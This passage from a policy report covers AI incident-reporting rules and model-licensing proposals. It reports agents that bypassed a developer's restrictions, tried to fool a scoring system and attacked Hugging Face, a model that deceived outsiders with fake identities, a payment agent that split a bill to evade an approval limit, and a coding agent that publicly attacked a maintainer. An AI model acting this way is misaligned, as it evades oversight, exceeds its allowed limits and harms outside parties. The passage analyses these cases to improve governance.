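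| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

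The source for California's deadlines is a summary by Brookings, a think tank. The European code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

All these reporting duties fall on the model's developer. A firm that builds a payment agent on someone else's model normally has none of them, even though it may be the first to see the agent fail.

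The penalties differ widely. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. For a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be €600 million.

California keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from the state's Public Records Act (bill text published by the law firm Sidley). The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, so there is no official count yet. Johnson (2025) of CalMatters notes that the summary will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models caused the incidents.

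The state also requires some information about models that the public cannot use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could warn officials early about a dangerous model, but they report the developer's own predictions, so if the developer underestimates a risk, the summary will understate it too.

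### The Hugging Face breach under the American definition

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, and actual harm follows.
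2. A catastrophic risk comes true, for example when one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

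OpenAI's agents injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories do not apply. Under the law, a loss of control counts only when it hurts someone, so the breach does not qualify, even though many people would call it a loss of control. Only the deception category remains. Arnold and Llerena split it into three elements, and the event must meet all three.

| Element | Evidence that the breach met it | Evidence that it did not |
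|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to fool its scoring system | The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people |
| Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, and nobody planned an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test with the usual cyber filters off |
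| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents worked together to attack a real company, and OpenAI did not directly detect it | There were no injuries and the financial loss was limited |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published detailed findings. They considered the first two elements arguable and the third the hardest to satisfy. The later evidence of attempts to fool the scorer strengthens the case that there was deception, but it changes the third element less. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. But the law also requires a risk of harm on the scale of 50 serious casualties or $1 billion, and copying four private code repositories falls far short of that.

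Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's officials decided the breach did not meet the threshold. Their reading is defensible, but it exposes a serious flaw in the law. To know whether it must report, a developer has to decide whether a model meant to deceive it and what the event implies about future catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to provide the information needed to answer such questions. They also note that even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

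SB 53 also did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents, according to Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article. The law's deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply to a model that deceived an outsider, as Mythos 5 did with its fake identities, however much harm resulted. The law also would not cover a payment agent that split a €40,000 bill to avoid a clerk's approval, because the approval limit belongs to the customer, not the developer.

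Legislators chose this narrow scope by amending the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that the amendments limited some categories to events that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the state should have adopted his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats changed. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

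### The same breach under the EU AI Act

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report of this breach but may not require one in similar cases. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules.

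Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. On one reading, the exemption depends on the developer's intentions, so an accidental escape remains part of an exempt test. On the other, the test becomes real-world testing once the model reaches someone else's computers. The second reading is better for safety, because the first would give the least oversight to developers whose containment fails.

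A second limit is that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. Most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on the unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, which strengthens the case for a report. If every agent had used the research model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack.

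The Act is also vague about how serious an event must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that the agents targeted the registry in May and, they said, looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident to report. But OpenAI was assessing its own conduct, and without the researchers, nobody outside the company would have known about the event.

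Reports conflict about whether OpenAI reported the takeover of the German website, which agents had used as a message board. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed a filing. OpenAI may have filed between the two articles. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the takeover, so the Act probably did not set a deadline for reporting it.

The EU has one clear advantage over California in that its authority can demand more information after a first report, so it matters less if that report is brief. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the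 use of their models.

### Control incidents in federal guidance

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force demanded disclosures from developers. The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

The agencies' guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, and has a separate category for *control near misses*. Unlike most of the state definition, the definition of a control incident does not require harm to anyone, and a developer does not have to decide whether the agent meant to deceive. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The split €40,000 bill probably would too, since the agent evaded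 its operator's limit. The word "significant" is still open to dispute, though much less so than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The guidance creates no penalties, but SB 53 could give such documents legal force. The California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then choose to meet the federal standard instead, and would break state law if it made that choice and failed to meet the standard. This could quickly replace the state's definition with a better one, but only for developers that chose the federal standard.

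### Learning or accountability

Incident-reporting laws can aim to help an industry learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems pursue both aims, because each tends to require a different design.

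| Design choice | Usual choice for learning | Usual choice for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | An agency that cannot punish the reporter | A regulator with power to enforce rules |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, with legal protection | Mandatory, with penalties for silence |
| Identity of the reporter | Confidential, so that analysts can still ask questions | Companies give their names; outsiders and employees may stay anonymous |
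| Events covered | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly severe harm |

SB 53's penalties and high reporting threshold suit accountability, while its confidentiality and anonymised summaries suit learning. The combination does not serve either aim especially well, because the threshold excludes most of the events developers could learn from, and the confidentiality prevents the public from holding a particular company responsible.

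The evidence for near-miss reporting comes mainly from other industries. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, but if it is even a tenth of that, or 30 to 1, a law that requires reports only of harmful events would miss about 97% of all near misses and harmful events.

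A voluntary system depends on people being willing to report these events. Unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI developers have almost no unions. They also compete fiercely and already withhold technical details needed to learn from an incident. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. Voluntary reporting may work better for individual engineers than for their employers, provided the engineers' identities stay confidential.

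Mandatory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Developers may use the EU AI Act's exemption for pre-market testing in a similar way, because they can describe a lot of work as testing.

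Vague rules can also help companies avoid disclosure. When American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, some denied that a problem was a defect or that it was related to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problem. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether words such as "deceptive" and "serious" apply to an incident.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, since no one party sees everything. In a European Commission survey, 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Similarly, a company whose payment agent fails will probably call the firm that sold it, and the model's developer may never hear about it. California accepts reports from the public, which helps, but its law does not require the seller to pass on what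 customers report.

### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases to see whether it would pick out the incidents that deserve attention. Assessors first determine whether AI helped cause the event. Some events, such as the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control, call for immediate escalation even if nobody has been harmed. For the rest, assessors consider severity, spread across borders, whether the damage is permanent, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share.

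The framework escalated five of the ten cases, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. It worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Both alerts concerned agents. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database on Moltbook, an agent platform, and reached 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, so the case qualified only under the near-miss criterion. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

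Gomez and colleagues then compared their results with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and identified four ways in which such laws miss incidents:

- *They wait for harm.* A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether the person used it. SB 53's deception category is the only trigger in the two laws that clearly works without confirmed harm.
- *They judge each incident alone.* At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might seem a moderate harm, but millions of them are a severe one.
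- *Their thresholds are hard to apply.* The EU's reference to fundamental rights is too broad for a developer to check against its data, while California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are precise but leave out most serious events.
- *They look for events with a beginning and an end.* OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no single incident to report.

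The second problem matters a great deal for agents because thousands of customers can use copies of the same agent. If a fault costs each of 10,000 businesses €9,000, the total is €90 million, but each business may regard its own loss as a minor dispute with a supplier. That total is still less than a tenth of California's damage threshold. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, partly avoid this problem by requiring firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. DORA also uses several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000.

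For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and requiring a report when the rate of harm falls outside it, as banks do with fraud. The same method could work for small breaches by agents. For example, a developer might report when the share of tasks in which agents exceed their permissions doubles within a month. But regulators would first have to agree on what to count, and developers would all have to count it the same way.

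The study is a useful critique of the laws, but it does not measure how many incidents they miss. The researchers tested their own framework on only ten cases, which they chose themselves, and made judgments that other assessors might dispute. They also designed the framework to group related incidents and catch near misses, so it naturally caught cases that laws without these features would miss. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for their first criticism. It happened after they had finished, and California's threshold excluded it largely because nobody suffered the required harm.

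### Candour and legal exposure

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach within about two days of discovering its agents' role. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena may well be justified, but other developers can see that disclosure brought OpenAI legal trouble it might have avoided by staying silent.

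Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be used in a lawsuit. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but it is plausible that this protection would increase reporting. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which is worse than reporting little because investigators cannot later recover logs that were never kept.

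Existing protections for AI developers who report incidents are weak. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts reports from public records requests, which keeps them away from journalists and competitors. Neither protection prevents an attorney general from investigating the incident or a victim from suing over it.

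*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a safe harbour protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back gradually as long as they participated in good faith. A company that stopped reporting would then lose money, even without a law requiring it to report.

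Promising not to fine a developer would achieve little in California, where the maximum penalty is $1 million. The same promise would be worth far more in the EU, where fines can reach hundreds of millions of euros. The FAA's similar promise to pilots also protects their licences, but AI developers currently have no licences.

Full immunity from lawsuits would be a stronger incentive to report, but it would prevent victims from recovering their losses. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to absorb its losses from an attack by another company's agents because that company had reported it. A better compromise is to treat the report like an American air accident report, keeping it out of court but leaving victims free to sue. The protection should also depend on the developer reporting promptly and completely and preserving the evidence, so that a short, vague report doesn't qualify.

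No safe harbour will make developers entirely candid, since a report can also damage a company's reputation or share price. A legal duty to report the most serious events is still necessary.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for the American and European rules. Most address problems that the 2026 incidents had already exposed.

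| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Most state categories require injury or major damage |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Many of the known incidents happened during tests, some with unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI set the questions and dates for METR's inquiry |
| Make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them | Hugging Face announced the attack days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible |
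| Specify which data developers must preserve | Developers may delete logs before anyone notices an incident |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Disclosure can lead to investigations and lawsuits |
| Require repairs, check them, and share the lessons | A report does not by itself prevent a similar failure at another company |

The recommendations on near misses and internal use are the most urgent, because without them an authority may never learn of events that the other five are meant to address. Safe harbours and independent investigations conflict somewhat, because a developer may hesitate to report a near miss if the report will bring investigators into its offices. The law should therefore reserve compulsory investigations for events serious enough that the developer must report them anyway.

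Critics worry about the burden of reporting. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, run by 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating each other. Similarly, an AI developer could soon have to report one breach to several states, the federal government and the EU, each with its own form and deadline. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer should have to send only a short notice during an emergency and provide details once it has contained the problem. Governments could also agree on a single form, which would take little effort.

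A more difficult objection is that the authority would receive too many reports. Suppose that a developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in one task out of 100,000. If each case needed its own report, the authority would receive 365,000 a year from that developer alone, more than three times as many as NASA received from all of American aviation in 2023. Most would be trivial, and staff might overlook the few that were not. The law should therefore require individual reports only for serious events and near misses, and regular totals for the rest. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let developers combine and anonymise them.

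Serious incidents will be hard to distinguish from trivial ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition as it learns. This is sensible for a technology that changes so quickly, but an agency can also take years to decide, as happened with the cyberattack law.

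Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Tim Laseter warns that badly designed rules could also reduce voluntary reporting and leave governments less informed. The remedy is to set minimum standards for monitoring along with the duty to report. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because staff went back through old records, and a law should not discourage such searches.

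Detailed reports raise the same confidentiality concerns as transcripts, but other developers can't guard against a failure they don't know about. Arnold and Llerena would let authorities share reports confidentially with other governments and warn companies exposed to a flaw. They also want as much public discussion as security allows, since outside experts helped explain the Hugging Face breach within days. The authority could keep the full report secret and publish a version without the exploitable details, but it should normally name the developer and the model. California plans to anonymise its summaries, which would hide the information a business needs when choosing an agent.

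In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that relies on developers' expertise while allowing the state to check their claims. They add that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state cannot do much checking if developers may lawfully omit an event like the Hugging Face breach.

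## Licensing high-risk models: proposals, bills and government practice

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Several proposals would give the government clear legal power to stop a dangerous model, but few would require a full licence.

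### The parts of a licence

A licensing law has to specify which models need a licence, at what stage they need it, and what evidence is required. It also has to specify who decides, what conditions they may set, what happens when the model changes, and how a developer can appeal. Suppose a developer trains a new model to run payment agents like the manufacturer's.

The *trigger* could be computing power, capability or use. Computing power is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A capability test is a better guide, but testers can run it only once the model exists. A trigger based on use, such as control over payments, would catch a risky agent whatever model it ran on, but the authority might have to deal with thousands of businesses. This developer used 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, three times California's threshold for frontier models. If a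 licensing law used the same threshold, the developer would need a licence whatever the model was for.

The *stage* at which a licence is required involves a trade-off between acting early and having more evidence. A licence to train can stop a dangerous model from being built, but the authority has no model to test and can judge only the developer's plans and security. A licence to release rests on better evidence but may come too late. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release licence would not have covered it. The law could therefore require one licence before staff use a model widely and another before customers do.

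The developer submits a safety case as *evidence*. It includes 3,000 test runs in which the agent could have bypassed its approval limit but did not, and an outside tester repeats some of them. These results are still consistent with a breach rate as high as one in 1,000, which would mean up to 1,000 breaches a day if customers' agents make a million payments a day. The authority could refuse the licence or grant it with *conditions*, such as a cap on each customer's total daily payments, enforced by a separate program that the agent cannot alter.

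The *decision-maker* could be a government agency, a court or a government-approved private auditor. The law also needs a rule for late decisions. Letting the developer go ahead once a deadline passes puts the risk of a slow decision on the public, while making it wait puts the burden of the delay on the developer.

Four months later, the developer retrains the model to finish longer tasks. This update takes only 2% of the original computing power and adds no features, but the agent now splits bills to avoid the limit in one run out of 200. A rule based only on computing power or new features would let the developer release the update without telling anyone. If the developer had to repeat the original test, the new version would fail about 15 of the 3,000 runs.

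If the authority finds the fault after release, it can suspend the licence for the update and let customers return to the earlier version. The developer can appeal, first to a hearing officer and then to a court. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can obey a suspension within minutes, but all customers then lose the new version at the same time.

### From Altman's testimony to 2026

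In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, the strongest they considered being a licence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, went further. Its *Vision into Action* put the burden of proof on the developer and proposed giving independent auditors the authority to prohibit a release.

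American policy moved away from licensing over the next two years. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs but not to get permission for them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that year that would have required testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), but Congress did not pass it.

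In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of another leading developer, Anthropic, revived the idea. He wrote that regulation of frontier models should be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. By then the government was already doing something similar without a statute.

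### The June order and the two interventions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. An early draft would have required a government review of up to 90 days before a model's release. On 21 May Trump refused to sign it, saying it could reduce America's advantage, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for voluntary access to models for up to 30 days before release.

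The order directs the National Security Agency to lead the development of a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model" and enters the review. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies might come to feel obliged to follow the review periods and the partner scheme.

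On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Export rules can cover access by foreigners inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have little choice but to withdraw a model entirely. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

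On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this restriction and knew who the partners were. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned a general launch. Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, that the administration had approved a wide release.

The administration finished a fuller framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from the news site The Information, reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

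The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary promises, followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check. The accord gives nobody the power to stop a release, so it resembles a licence much less than the June interventions do.

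### Licensing without a procedure

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. No single step is a licence, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days will not treat the next request as optional.

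The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but critics on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary approval system. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to these models, although two interventions do not establish that every release now needs approval, and OpenAI could in theory have refused.

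As a procedure, it lacks almost every part that a licensing law would have to specify.

| Part of a licence | What developers and the public could find out by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A secret score on a classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Evidence | No published list of what a developer must supply |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Department in Anthropic's case; unclear in OpenAI's |
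| Deadline | Up to 30 days of early access, but no published deadline for a decision |
| Conditions | Negotiated privately, including who counts as a trusted partner |
| Updates | No public rule |
| Appeal | No procedure designed for the purpose |

Conner adds that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government. This matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which depend on early access to models.

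Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But the threshold for review need not be secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that export rules for computer hardware use public measures such as processor speed. The government could publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review and keep the tests classified.

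The review also covers only part of the danger, because a test of hacking skill does not measure whether an agent will attack outsiders without being asked. Mythos 5 returned on 1 July, and by the end of the month it had acted against real people and organisations in the AI Security Institute's test, though with its cyber filters off. An authority deciding whether to license an agent needs evidence about its conduct as well as its skill.

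### Who could stop a model under each proposal

Five proposals were under discussion in early December 2026. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte's bill in the House of Representatives. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a set of principles, summarised in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

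Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web covered the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The newest proposal is Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

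| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; in committee | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles only; no bill text | An independent auditor, by not confirming that the model meets federal standards | Failure to meet the standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September; not passed | Congress, through the ban itself | The system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits |
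| Anthropic's leaked bill | A draft that Anthropic has said it will partly rewrite | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's outline | An essay | The government, which could block risky training | An unacceptable risk; also a compulsory wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Only Cantwell's framework would work like an ordinary licence, because developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met standards written by NIST, the federal standards institute. Those standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and might include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide thought government experts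 would suit tests about weapons, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether an agent deceives its operator.

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The auditor would judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, but the developer could release a model without the auditor's approval. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

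The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and lapse after at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would then have another 30 days to decide. A final order could replace the provisional one for 90 days, so a first suspension could last 135 days in total. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could not go to court until the final order was issued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

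This procedure requires written reasons, sets deadlines and ends with review by a judge. A suspension would also be harder to evade, because an order would normally cover retrained versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output. The bill would also make any loss of control of a model a reportable incident, even if no one was injured, whereas California's law requires an injury.

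But the bar for suspension is very high, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Commerce officials could disagree about whether an event like the Hugging Face attack showed such a risk.

Two technical choices in the bill would weaken it further as models change. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the bill. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" mainly as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, so the retrained payment model, which has no new features but breaks its limits more often, might not count. The department would have to write criteria for such cases within 180 days,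 which could close some of the gap.

Anthropic's leaked bill would give officials less freedom than any of the others, because they would have to convince a court before blocking a model. This would protect developers from a repeat of what happened in June, but the agent might keep working while the case was in court. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so it would do little to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

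Six weeks later, Amodei outlined considerably more requirements, including risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the company, and a compulsory wait before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a trial period of only 14 days for itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, which is one of the better arguments for a law that applies to all of them.

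The dispute over whether federal law should replace state laws may decide which of these proposals survives. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Amodei now argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called an override of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, takes the opposite view and warns that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

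Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to want heavier rules but notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who favours light ones. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's outline has been poorly received outside Anthropic. A licence like Cantwell's is therefore unlikely to become law soon.

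### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Licensing can keep competitors out, and the companies that ask for it are often those best able to afford it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) assessed licensing, disclosure, registration and audits. They warn that licensing could strengthen established AI companies and that regulators may lack the expertise to run it. The same compliance cost is a greater burden for a smaller company, since $10 million is 0.2% of $5 billion in revenue but 20% of $50 million.

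Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would make common-cause failures more likely. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, more of the world's software will depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

Legislators can reduce the first problem by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers. For frontier developers, a licence would also cost little compared with the billions of dollars they spend on computing. But exempting companies by size assumes that small companies build less dangerous agents, which may stop being true as training gets cheaper. Licensing risky uses would spread the burden differently, because every developer that wanted to sell payment agents, for example, would face the same test regardless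 of size.

The objection about shared flaws is harder to answer. A licensing authority could set conditions that limit how many critical services depend on one model, but none of the five proposals includes such a rule.

### Delay

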